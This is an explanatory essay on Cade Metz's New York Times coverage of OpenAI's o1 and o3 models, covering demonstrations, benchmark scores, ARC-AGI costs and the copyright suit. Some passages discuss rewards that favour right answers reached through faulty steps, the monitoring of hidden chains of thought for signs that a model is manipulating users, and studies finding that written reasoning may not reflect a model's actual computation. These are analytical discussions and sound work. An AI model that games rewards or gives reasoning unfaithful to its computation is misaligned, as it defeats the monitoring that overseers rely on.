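# Cade Metz's reporting on OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models

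## The two articles and how they were reported

In 2024 The New York Times published two news stories by Cade Metz about artificial intelligence systems that, according to their maker OpenAI, could "reason" through problems in mathematics, science and computer programming. *OpenAI Unveils New ChatGPT That Can Reason Through Math and Science* (2024) came out on 12 September and covered o1. *OpenAI Unveils New A.I. That Can ‘Reason’ Through Math and Science Problems* (2024) came out on 20 December and covered o1's successor, o3. A reader named John Clark forwarded the December story to a mailing list the next morning. Only the December headline has quotation marks around "reason", though Metz also used them in the body of the September story.

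Other newspapers reprinted both stories. The Deccan Herald ran the first, and The Telegraph of India ran the second as *OpenAI unveils new artificial intelligence system that can 'reason' through maths* (2024). A paper that reprints a Times article may trim or retitle it, and The Telegraph added an item about an Italian privacy fine. The wording is consistent where it can be compared. The Japan Times (2024) opened with the same paragraphs as the Deccan Herald, and the passage that the website Human Progress quoted from the Times's December text matches The Telegraph's apart from spelling. A sentence missing from a reprint may still have been in the original.

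Metz covers AI from San Francisco. He studied English at Duke University, spent his summers as a programmer at IBM, and worked at PC Magazine, The Register and Wired, according to the Computer History Museum's *Cade Metz*. He joined the Times in 2017. His book *Genius Makers*, about the researchers and entrepreneurs who brought AI to Google and Facebook, came out in March 2021, according to Duke University's *Cade Metz, Duke English Alum, Technology Correspondent*. In 2026 the Times chose him to start an AI beat on its Science desk, according to SV Authors Fest's *Cade Metz*.

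### The basic terms

Both stories concern large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, runs on one. Models trained this way produce fluent prose but also regularly present false statements as fact, errors that researchers call hallucinations. In a December 2025 PBS interview with Geoff Bennett, Metz blamed the method itself. He said chatbots "are probability engines", so some percentage of their answers will be wrong (Bennett and Cuevas, 2025).

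Mathematics was a particular weakness. Niloofar Mireshghallah, a researcher, told the University of Washington (2024) in the week after o1 launched that a system that predicts the next word has trouble working out rules, and that mathematics requires going back and forth and deducing. A reasoning model is a language model trained to do this extra work step by step before it answers. It writes the steps in ordinary language, and together they are called its chain of thought. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which outputs that earn a reward become more likely.

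Companies compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Some people in the field also read benchmark scores as signs of progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a hypothetical AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Researchers disagree about how to define AGI.

### From o1-preview to o3

On Thursday 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a preview version of o1, and a smaller, cheaper model called o1-mini (OpenAI, 2024). ChatGPT Plus and Team subscribers could use both immediately, but were limited to 30 messages a week with o1-preview and 50 with o1-mini. Five days later, OpenAI raised the limits to 50 a week for o1-preview and 50 a day for o1-mini. The preview could not browse the web or accept uploaded files, and OpenAI conceded that its existing model, GPT‑4o, would be more capable "for many common cases" in the near term.

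In the same launch post, OpenAI gave test results for "the next model update", which was not yet on sale. The Deccan Herald's text of Metz's story uses "OpenAI o1" throughout for both the product on sale and the technology behind a test score, so a reader would naturally assume that subscribers were getting the system that had earned the score.

OpenAI released the full o1 from preview in early December, on the first day of a promotional run it called "12 Days of OpenAI". Quartz reported that the company simultaneously introduced ChatGPT Pro, a $200-a-month subscription with a more advanced version of o1. In his first story, in September, Metz wrote that paying customers already had o1. In his second, in December, he wrote that OpenAI had begun selling it "earlier this month". Both statements are right if the first refers to the preview and the second to the finished model.

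Google then brought out a rival in the same week as the o3 news. Metz named the model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, and reported that Google had shared it with a small number of testers. On Friday 20 December, OpenAI closed its twelve days by announcing o3 and o3-mini. Altman said the company had skipped "o2" out of respect for Telefónica, which owns a mobile operator of that name. The public could not use either model, but safety and security researchers could sign up to test them. Altman expected to launch o3-mini around the end of January and o3 shortly after, while Metz gave the timing as "early next year". Fortune (2025) reported the release of o3 on 16 April, almost four months after the announcement.

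### The September demonstration

Metz had sources for the o1 story beyond the launch post. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Szymon Sidor, a technical fellow, talked to him and gave the Times a demonstration. They showed him the chatbot solving an acrostic, which Metz described as much more complex than an ordinary crossword. The chatbot also answered a doctorate-level chemistry question and diagnosed an illness from a detailed report of a patient's symptoms and history.

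A reporter could check the acrostic on the spot. In a typical acrostic, the solver answers clues and copies the letters into a grid, where they spell out a quotation. Wrong answers leave gibberish, so someone with no technical training can see whether the solution works. To know that the chemistry and diagnosis answers were right, Metz needed an expert or an answer key, and the syndicated text mentions neither.

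Three successes also cannot establish a success rate. Readers of the syndicated text cannot learn who picked the problems, how many others OpenAI tried, or whether the older ChatGPT would have failed on the same ones. If the acrostic had already appeared in print with its solution, that solution might have been in the model's training data. The demonstration still had some value, because Metz saw the product produce answers, which a reporter working from a press release does not, and he could question two of the people who built it.

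Metz was less able to check Pachocki and Sidor's account of how o1 worked. "It can think through the problem — in English," Pachocki told him. But OpenAI hid the chain of thought from ordinary users, as the developer Simon Willison (2024) reported on launch day in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, under the heading "Hidden reasoning tokens" (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reproduced part of a real chain of thought, which ran to about 800 words before the model produced a short program for rearranging a table of numbers. The newsletter could do this only because OpenAI had published the example. Unless Pachocki and Sidor showed Metz the raw steps, he had to trust their description or rely on samples that the company had selected.

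OpenAI had given the government AI safety institutes of the United States and Britain early access to a research version of the system, but the syndicated text cites neither. Its only source outside OpenAI is Angela Fan, a research scientist at Meta, which was building similar technology. Readers who subscribed to ChatGPT could test o1-preview on their own questions the same day, an option Metz's December readers would not have.

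### The December presentation

Metz worked from the online presentation in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, introduced o3, and his story shows no sign of a private demonstration. He quotes only Altman in the syndicated text: "This model is incredible at programming." Metz also reported Altman's concession that at least one OpenAI programmer could still beat o3 on a competitive programming test. In *o3 oh my*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounted the same moment as a joke about a colleague who had a few more months to enjoy being ahead.

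A reporter watching the livestream could confirm little beyond what OpenAI had said, because only the company and its testers could use o3. Metz followed the usual practice of attributing the performance claims to the company, and he noted in the second paragraph that only testers had access. The syndicated text does not mention that one result had outside confirmation. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a well-known set of puzzle tests, had verified o3's score on them.

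The December article reused a fair amount of the September one. In The Telegraph's copy, five of the thirteen paragraphs rework passages from the o1 article: the wider effort to build reasoning systems, how such systems tackle a problem in steps, the debut of ChatGPT, the untruths it picked up from the internet, and reinforcement learning. Reporters on deadline often reuse background, and these paragraphs were as sound in December as in September. But the other paragraphs are mostly about the presentation, along with Google's rival system, a warning that o3 could still hallucinate, and some lines on the cost of computing power.

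### The lawsuit

The Times was suing OpenAI while Metz wrote both stories. A bracketed disclosure near the end of the December story says that the paper "sued OpenAI in December", alleging copyright infringement of news content. The Times had filed the suit almost a year earlier, on 27 December 2023, as Bloomberg Law reported that day in *New York Times Sues Microsoft, OpenAI for Copyright Breaches (3)*, but anyone reading the disclosure in the last days of December 2024 would think the suit was at most a few weeks old. The most likely explanation is that the paper reused a stock sentence that had been accurate for most of 2024 but was now out of date. The disclosure also omits Microsoft, the other main defendant.

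The Deccan Herald's copy of the September story has no disclosure. This is weak evidence about what the Times printed, because newspapers cut stories from the end and drop bracketed asides.

The suit is directly relevant to the subject of the articles. In its complaint, The New York Times (2023) alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft built their models by copying millions of its articles, and that the resulting products compete with it. In his stories, Metz describes how ChatGPT learned from text "culled from across the internet". His examples of that text in September were Wikipedia articles, books and chat logs, but in December the list began with news articles, the subject of the suit. Metz had also led a Times investigation in 2024 into how AI companies gathered their data. Readers therefore had good reason to want the disclosure, with a correct date. However, neither story reads as hostile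 to OpenAI, and the company gave the paper a demonstration more than eight months into the litigation.

The case was still open two years later. OpenAI relies on the legal doctrine of fair use, but the Times disputes that training a model transforms the articles enough to qualify, Axios reported in *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Both sides were waiting for a summary judgment ruling at the start of November 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

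### What other outlets led with

Metz opened the September story with chatbots' flaws. They "sometimes struggle with simple math problems", he wrote, their code is often buggy, and they occasionally make things up. He then introduced o1 as something that "could alleviate these flaws".

Few other outlets opened their reports as the Times did. At Bloomberg, Rachel Metz (2024), a different reporter from Cade Metz, began *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* with the code name "Strawberry", the model's "human-like reasoning" and OpenAI's wish to stay ahead in a crowded market, then turned to the billions the company was trying to raise. Her sources were OpenAI's blog post and some posts on X by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. She also reported that the model did its intermediate work out of the user's sight, which the syndicated Times text does not mention. Semafor's *New OpenAI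 model ‘capable of reason’* (2024) led with a possible step towards "humanlike cognition", then gave one of its two paragraphs to a cognitive scientist's warning, taken from the Financial Times, that earlier claims about reasoning had collapsed under scrutiny. Axios's *OpenAI releases "Strawberry" model with better reasoning* (2024) covered the gains in mathematics and coding, then OpenAI's safety claims that the new approach was easier to explain and kept more closely to its guardrails.

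All of the reports took their central claim from OpenAI, that a model can solve harder questions if it spends longer on them, and none of the reporters had run their own tests. Unlike the others, Metz began with the faults that ordinary users already knew about, and he had watched the system work. The syndicated text also omits the code name and the fundraising, which leaves more room for explanation.

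By December the difference had narrowed. Metz opened the o3 story with the announcement and the company's claim to have beaten the industry's leading systems on benchmarks, and moved the faults of chatbots to the middle. Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI Unveils More Advanced Reasoning Model in Race With Google* (2024), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, mentioned the rivalry with Google in its first sentence, while Metz first mentioned it in the fifth paragraph. Quartz led with the end of the twelve-day publicity campaign and quoted Altman on "the next phase of AI". The three reports differed in emphasis but drew on the same livestream, and Metz had little that the others could not also get because he had no demonstration or interview of his own.

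## How Metz explained machine reasoning

Metz began his explanation of o1 with the older ChatGPT. In the September story, as published in the Deccan Herald, he wrote that a chatbot learns by "pinpointing patterns" in internet text and, because the internet is full of falsehoods, learns to repeat them. OpenAI tried to reduce these flaws with reinforcement learning, in which the system works through many mathematics problems and learns which methods reach the right answer. The finished product then spends time on a question, tries to break it down, and solves it in steps, "each one building on the next".

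The outline is sound, but its first step is weak because falsehoods on the internet explain only some errors. A model that only predicts likely words would get sums wrong even if every sentence in its training text were true. Niloofar Mireshghallah described another cause in UW News' *AI researcher discusses the new version of ChatGPT's advances in math* (2024). She said a model that predicted one word wrong "kind of had to commit", since its later predictions were partly based on the mistake. A model that writes out its steps and tests them has a chance to recover.

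Metz reused this account in December, replacing "methods" with "techniques" and omitting the remark that training can take weeks or months. He added that breaking a problem into pieces can take far more computing power than an ordinary chatbot needs, which can be expensive. The syndicated September text contains nothing about this expense.

### One sum, four attempts

Both stories cover the training in a few sentences. Suppose, for example, that a model is asked to calculate 17 × 24, which is 408, and produces four different attempts equally often. A program compares only the final number with an answer key, and the reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

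| Attempt | Reward | Chance at the start | After one update | After ten updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; total 408 | 1 | 25% | 28.1% | 43.5% |
| No steps; answer 398 | 0 | 25% | 21.9% | 6.5% |
| 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 58; total 398 | 0 | 25% | 21.9% | 6.5% |
| 17 × 20 = 350; 17 × 4 = 58; total 408 | 1 | 25% | 28.1% | 43.5% |

In this toy version, each attempt has a score that starts at zero, and the chance that the model makes that attempt is proportional to *e* raised to the score. Each update changes the score by the attempt's current chance multiplied by its reward minus the average reward. At the start, each attempt has a chance of 0.25 and the average reward is 0.5, so a correct attempt's score rises by 0.25 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.125 and a wrong one's falls by the same amount. The model's share of right answers rises from 50% to 56% after one update and to 87%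 after ten.

A real model has billions of adjustable numbers rather than a list of four attempts. These numbers set the probability of each next fragment of text, and training changes them. A change that makes the model more likely to split 24 into 20 and 4 will tend to make it more likely to split 35 into 30 and 5 as well, which is presumably what Metz meant when he wrote that the system "can identify patterns".

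The last row of the table contains two mistakes that cancel out, and it gains exactly as much as the first row. A reward for right answers favours whatever text leads to them. That text usually contains sound steps, but the reward doesn't guarantee that it will.

OpenAI did not publish o1's reward scheme at launch. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed more about its reasoning model, R1. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, DeepSeek's researchers ran the model's code against test cases from competitions and gave a separate reward when the model described how it had reached an answer. An early version mixed English and Chinese until they added a reward for sticking to one language. So when Pachocki told Metz that o1 thinks "in English", he was describing something developers may have to train a model to do.

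### What OpenAI's technical account adds

On the day of Metz's September story, OpenAI also published a more technical post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). According to the post, reinforcement learning taught o1 to refine its chain of thought by correcting its mistakes, breaking hard steps into simpler ones and changing approach when the current one fails. Metz conveyed most of this in everyday language. The Deccan Herald's copy of his article doesn't mention error correction, but the Times's summary line describes the chatbot as trying "to identify mistakes", so the original may have said more.

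Neither syndicated text uses the phrase "chain of thought", though Semafor used it in a two-paragraph item the same evening. Readers can follow Metz without the term, but it refers to actual text that the model writes and that somebody could read. Pachocki meant "think through the problem — in English" almost literally, but without the term it sounds like a figure of speech.

Metz also left out the finding that OpenAI put first, which was that o1's accuracy on the AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, rose with computing power. OpenAI charted accuracy against the computing power used in training and, separately, against the power used in answering (test-time compute). Both charts show computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each further step along the axis multiplies the cost. Metz's December sentence about expense captures part of this, but he did not explain that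 the developer can choose how much thinking to pay for, and that the same model's score depends on that choice.

Mireshghallah made a similar point when UW News read her Pachocki's quote from the Times. She said that "take its time" simplifies what researchers call test-time computation. She also described a commercial motive that the syndicated stories don't mention, which is that companies may have reached the point where more data and bigger models no longer help much.

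The largest omission concerns the hidden chain of thought, which OpenAI replaced with a summary written by the model. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and safety as reasons for hiding it. The safety argument was that staff might one day search the raw text for signs that a model was manipulating a user. Such monitoring works only if the company has not trained the raw text to look acceptable, and untrained text may contain things the company does not want to show the public. OpenAI qualified the whole argument with the words "Assuming it is faithful and legible". Readers of the syndicated article had no way to know that the company was only assuming the English steps to be an honest record.

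### The word "reason"

OpenAI wrote in its launch post that its models "can reason through complex tasks", with no quotation marks around "reason". Metz put quotation marks around the word when he first used it in each story. In September, it appeared in a sentence that begins "The company said", so the marks may only show that the word was OpenAI's. In December, he wrote in his own voice that o3 "is designed to 'reason'", and later put "think" in quotation marks too, which reads more like he was distancing himself from the words. After the first use of "reason", he dropped the marks and wrote of "the reasoning system" and of AI that "can reason through complex tasks".

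Editors usually write headlines, so the addition of quotation marks around "reason" in the December headline is weak evidence of Metz's own view. The Star's *OpenAI unveils artificial intelligence that can 'reason' through math and science problems* (2024), a Malaysian reprint, kept the marks. Human Progress' *OpenAI's New AI Can Reason Through Math and Science Problems* dropped them from the title but kept them in the passage it quoted.

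In September Metz wrote that companies want systems that solve problems in steps, "similar to how humans reason", but six paragraphs later he warned that the system "cannot necessarily reason like a human". The Telegraph's copy of his December story includes neither the comparison nor the warning. Metz wrote instead that systems like o3 rest on the same core technology as the original ChatGPT and so may still get things wrong. This caution is better because it gives a reason, whereas the September warning didn't explain how the machine's reasoning differs from a human's.

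### The March 2025 guide

In March 2025 the Times published a question-and-answer guide to machine reasoning. The Star's reprint, *How artificial intelligence reasons*, credits the Times but names no reporter, so Metz's authorship is likely but unconfirmed. One sentence, about learning which methods work by doing math problems, appears almost word for word in his September story. The guide also repeats the outdated statement that the Times sued OpenAI "in December".

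The guide defines reasoning in deflationary terms, saying it "just means" that a chatbot spends additional time on a problem. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, defined it by effort: "Reasoning is when the system does extra work after the question is asked." Klein's version is stronger, because a slow computer also takes additional time without doing extra work. Both definitions turn a philosophical claim into something an engineer can measure. But near the top, the guide also raises the question of whether AI can "actually reason like a human", which a definition based on time or effort cannot answer.

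The guide improves on the news stories in other ways. It explains that people could already ask the first ChatGPT to show its working, but the newer systems do so unprompted and at greater length. It gives the motive that Mireshghallah had mentioned six months earlier, that companies had used up almost all the text on the internet. It also distinguishes two processes that a reader of the September story could easily confuse. Reinforcement learning happens during training, over months, while reasoning happens after a user asks a question and lasts seconds or minutes.

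Jerry Tworek, then a researcher at OpenAI, said of the training, "It is a little like training a dog." In his analogy, the system gets a cookie when it does well and a scolding when it does not. This explains the reward clearly, but unlike a dog, which keeps learning, a model finishes its training before customers use it. Tworek himself complained about this after he left OpenAI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* quotes him as saying on a podcast that there is no very good mechanism for a model to update its knowledge when it fails.

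### Whether the written steps reflect the computation

The Times returned to the chain of thought in a May 2025 story about hallucinations. IEEE ComSoc's *Sources*, a blog post that reuses much of that story, quotes Aryo Pradipta Gema, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh and a fellow at Anthropic: "What the system says it is thinking is not necessarily what it is thinking." The post itself makes the stronger claim that "in many cases" the displayed steps are unrelated to the final answer.

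Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested when a model settles on its answer and whether its written steps reveal this. They used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model whose internals outsiders can inspect, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected general-knowledge test that Gema helped to produce, mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond requires graduate-level science. At successive points in each response, the researchers tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

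- A probe, which is a small program trained for the purpose, read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.
- The researchers cut the reasoning off and made the model answer at once.
- A second language model read only the written steps and judged whether they had yet indicated an answer.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the reader of the text could predict the final answer. On the science questions, all three improved roughly together. The researchers measured the mismatch as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose. For R1, it was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast between question types was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

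In 215 of 522 R1 responses to recall questions, the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step to the last. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. But on a question about the programming language Python, R1 wrote at step 38 that the question concerned a newer version, and its written answer and the probe's prediction changed together. Such backtracking was about half as common in responses where the probe was confident throughout. Much of the visible reasoning on easy questions therefore has no effect on the answer, but on hard questions it seems to help determine it.

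These models are not o1 or o3, whose raw reasoning outsiders cannot inspect. The nearest evidence on OpenAI's commercial models comes from *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which describes a cruder test that deletes one written step and checks whether the answer changes. Most leading models failed by giving the same answer. OpenAI's o4-mini did much better. Removing a step changed its answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, though only 24% of the time on medical questions. The test presumably covered only the steps that o4-mini shows to users. Gema's "not necessarily" fits both studies well, but the Times's "unrelated" is too strong for hard problems, the kind that Metz's sources built o1 to solve.

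### Apple's puzzles and the reply

Metz described the industry's goal as systems that "carefully and logically" solve a problem step by step. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested how close the models of early 2025 had come to this goal. They used four puzzles that they could make larger, and checked every move with a simulator. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

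The group ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same systems. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's performance fell to almost zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models wrote less, although they had room to write more, and the drop was sharpest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Performance did not improve even when the researchers put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out.

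The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), was by its own account written mostly by a chatbot, Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve a river-crossing puzzle that has no solution for six or more pairs of people in a boat that holds three. Lawsen also argued that long answers run into output limits. At ten tokens a move, solving the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks would take about 330,000 tokens, and Apple allowed 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models, including o3, wrote correct ones for fifteen disks, though there were too few trials for firm statistics.

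The objection about the river puzzle is decisive for the cases it covers, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases in a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than twelve disks. But they have the stronger argument about length. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, far below the limit, and with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen accepted that the collapse comes early and suggested that models cut long answers short. That could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not a wrong move near the beginning. The short program is also weak evidence, because the Hanoi solution is a textbook exercise that the models had probably seen in training.

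In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council reran both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, but the model still failed at around eight disks. It solved river puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when a solution existed and the boat held four. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work.

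Apple's Hanoi tests had found a limit on what one model could reliably write out in one response. By November 2025, a different approach had passed that limit. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built around language models that completed a Hanoi task of more than a million moves, the length of a twenty-disk puzzle, without a mistake. The step-by-step problem solving Metz described can go much further when the surrounding system keeps errors from building up.

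## The test results he reported and those he left out

Metz's September story contains one test result. Metz wrote that OpenAI's previous technology had scored 13% on "the qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad" and that o1 scored 83%. Both figures match those in the launch post, where OpenAI did not name the exam either.

### One exam, several scores

The exam was the 2024 AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, as OpenAI stated in its technical post of the same day. Students sit one of two 15-question papers, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark it. The highest scorers go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and the organisers pick the national team for the international contest after further rounds. The phrase "the qualifying exam" therefore makes the AIME sound closer to the international contest than it is. OpenAI's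 technical post correctly called it a qualifier for the American olympiad.

OpenAI also published two scores for each model in an appendix:

| Model | One attempt per question | Majority vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the previous model | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview, released that day | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1, not yet on sale | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Metz's figures are the majority-vote scores of GPT-4o and o1. To get them, OpenAI had each model attempt every question 64 times and marked only its most common answer. Voting helps when a model's mistakes are scattered. If a model gets a question right in 40% of its attempts and no single wrong number comes up more than 10% of the time, one attempt will probably fail, but the right number is almost certain to be the most common over 64 attempts. If the model is right 20% of the time and makes the same mistake 50% of the time, voting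 makes failure almost certain. On the AIME, voting helped o1 more than it hurt, raising its score by about nine points.

o1's score rose further, to 93%, when OpenAI sampled 1,000 answers per question and ranked them with a trained scoring program. Extra attempts helped even more in programming. A version of o1 with extra training earned 213 points on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics when it was limited to 50 submissions per problem, as human contestants were. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it earned 362 points, enough for a gold medal.

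ChatGPT subscribers got one answer per question, from o1-preview. At the launch limit of 30 messages a week, collecting 64 attempts at a single problem would have taken them more than two weeks. The scores closest to their experience are 9.3% for the old model and 44.6% for the new one, a gain of 35 points, or half the gain in Metz's story. o1-preview and o1 were different models, and the 30-point gap between them on single attempts did not come from voting. OpenAI also ran o1 at its highest setting for thinking time unless it stated otherwise, but did not work out how much of the gap came from that.

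A careful reader of the technical post could get all this right at the time. The newsletter article *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, for example, gave o1's score as 74% and noted that the model "remains unavailable". OpenAI had simplified the results first, by putting the higher pair of numbers in its launch post without mentioning the votes.

The company had also picked the exam on which scores improved most. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, GPT-4o scored 50.6% on single attempts and o1 scored 77.3%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gain was under five points. But o1-preview, the version subscribers were using, scored 73.3% on GPQA Diamond, so those with science questions were getting nearly what OpenAI had advertised.

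Davis (2024) tested o1-preview on 105 original high-school and college-level science and mathematics problems, which he and Scott Aaronson had first given to GPT-4 in 2023. o1-preview did much better than GPT-4 but was "still considerably short of perfect", and it often failed on problems involving spatial reasoning. These results are more consistent with a model that gets just under half of the AIME right than with one that gets 83%.

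Leaving the exam unnamed caused confusion later. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* gave o3's AIME score as 88.9% and contrasted it with o1's 83% "in just a qualifying exam for the International Olympiad", as though the two models had taken different kinds of test.

### "Over 20 per cent"

In December, Metz reported two results, both in programming. The first was that o3 beat o1's accuracy "by over 20 per cent" on a set of everyday programming problems. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems that users had reported in open-source software projects. The model receives the project's code and the problem report and has to write a fix, which automated tests then check.

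According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Introduces o3 Pushing the Boundaries of AI Reasoning*, o3 solved 71.7% of the problems and o1 solved 48.9%. The difference can be stated in two ways:

- In percentage points, the gain is 71.7 − 48.9 = 22.8.
- Relative to o1's score, it is 22.8 ÷ 48.9, or about 47%.

Metz's phrase is true of the first figure but reads like the second. Someone who took it literally would add a fifth to o1's score and put o3 at about 59%. The wording probably came from OpenAI's presentation, because heise online's *OpenAI's new o3 model aims to outperform humans in reasoning benchmarks* also uses "over 20 percent". If so, OpenAI understated its own result and the reporters repeated the error. The following April, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported that o3 made "20 percent fewer major errors" than o1, a similar number, but a relative one that measures errors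 rather than successes.

o3 also had a large lead over other companies' systems on this test. The best rival listed in The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI o3 Model Is a Message From the Future* was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 51.8%.

His second result was that o3 "even outperformed its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on a competitive programming test". This compares their ratings on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, and does not describe a match between the two. The Algorithmic Bridge put o3 at 2727 and Pachocki at 2665. Codeforces uses a version of the Elo system from chess, in which a 62-point lead means the higher-rated player should win about 59% of the time. Against o1, rated 1891, o3 would be expected to win more than 99% of the time. Pachocki earned his rating in real contests, while OpenAI estimated o3's by running the model on recent contests it had not seen,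 as Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, explained in a post that Zvi quoted. The comparison worked well for telling general readers how good o3 was at programming, and it was more informative than the percentage.

### The mathematics and science scores

The syndicated December text describes a system for "math, science and computer programming", but both results it reports are for programming. OpenAI had also announced mathematics and science scores. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks*, o3 got 96.7% on the 2024 AIME, missing one question. That is 29 of the 30 questions on that year's two papers. It also got 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, on which McAleese gave o1's score as 78%.

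The number of attempts matters for these scores, as it did for o1's, and specialists could make mistakes about it. On the day of the announcement, the newsletter Interconnects corrected its post *OpenAI's o3* (2024) because the emailed version had used the notation for separate attempts to describe majority voting.

o3's most striking mathematics score was on FrontierMath, where it solved 25.2% of the problems and no other model had solved more than 2%. The research group Epoch AI published this benchmark in November 2024. It consists of several hundred original problems by professional mathematicians, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check, and Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers from the internet. Solving a quarter of these problems is a much stronger sign of mathematical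 ability than a near-perfect score on the AIME, which able teenagers can also achieve.

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch disclosed this only on 20 December, in a revision of its paper, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the funding. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch conceded that the group should have been more open. He said OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set Epoch held back, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but the company had graded its own model on a test it had funded and had mostly been able to see, and outsiders had to take the 25.2% score on trust. By leaving the score out, Metz avoided giving readers a result produced under a conflict of interest that he would have had little time to discover.

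### The ARC puzzles and what they cost

Metz's omission of the ARC-AGI-1 result is harder to defend, because outsiders had checked it. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few examples in which an unstated rule turns one coloured grid into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be that every shape drops to the bottom. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, so the puzzles are meant to require little prior knowledge and reward quick learning.

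In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet recalled that language models had taken four years to go from 0% on the ARC-AGI puzzles with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. o3 scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize does not publish, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power.

The extra computing power went to more attempts at each puzzle. o3 made six attempts per puzzle in the cheaper run and 1,024 in the expensive one, about 171 times as many, and scored about 12 points higher. Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so o3 did not think for longer on each attempt.

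Estimates of the cost have moved by a factor of ten, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3 and ARC Prize had to borrow prices from other models. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the first published figure, $6,677 for a cheap run on 400 public puzzles, which works out at about $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize switched to the much higher price of o1-pro in March 2025 and to that of o3-pro in December 2025. The same token counts then give very different bills:

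| Prices as of | Per million tokens | Cheaper run, per puzzle | Expensive run, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The top row agrees with the estimate of about $3,400 a puzzle that Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARC de Triumph* attributed to Chollet. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. At any of these prices, o3 cost more than a person, and the 87.5% run cost hundreds or thousands of times more. Metz's remark that such systems "can also be expensive" would have been much more informative if he had included one of these figures.

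o3 had also practised. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles. This was within the rules, since those puzzles exist for training and the test used others. But the test is meant to measure how well a system handles something new, and a system that has seen hundreds of similar puzzles has at least learned the format. ARC Prize had not tested an untrained version, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the practice had helped. The benchmark was also getting easier to beat by other means, and a combination of low-cost entries to ARC Prize's own competition could score 81% on a separate private set. Chollet nonetheless called o3's result a "genuine breakthrough", while denying that it amounted to AGI.

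### The o3 that went on sale

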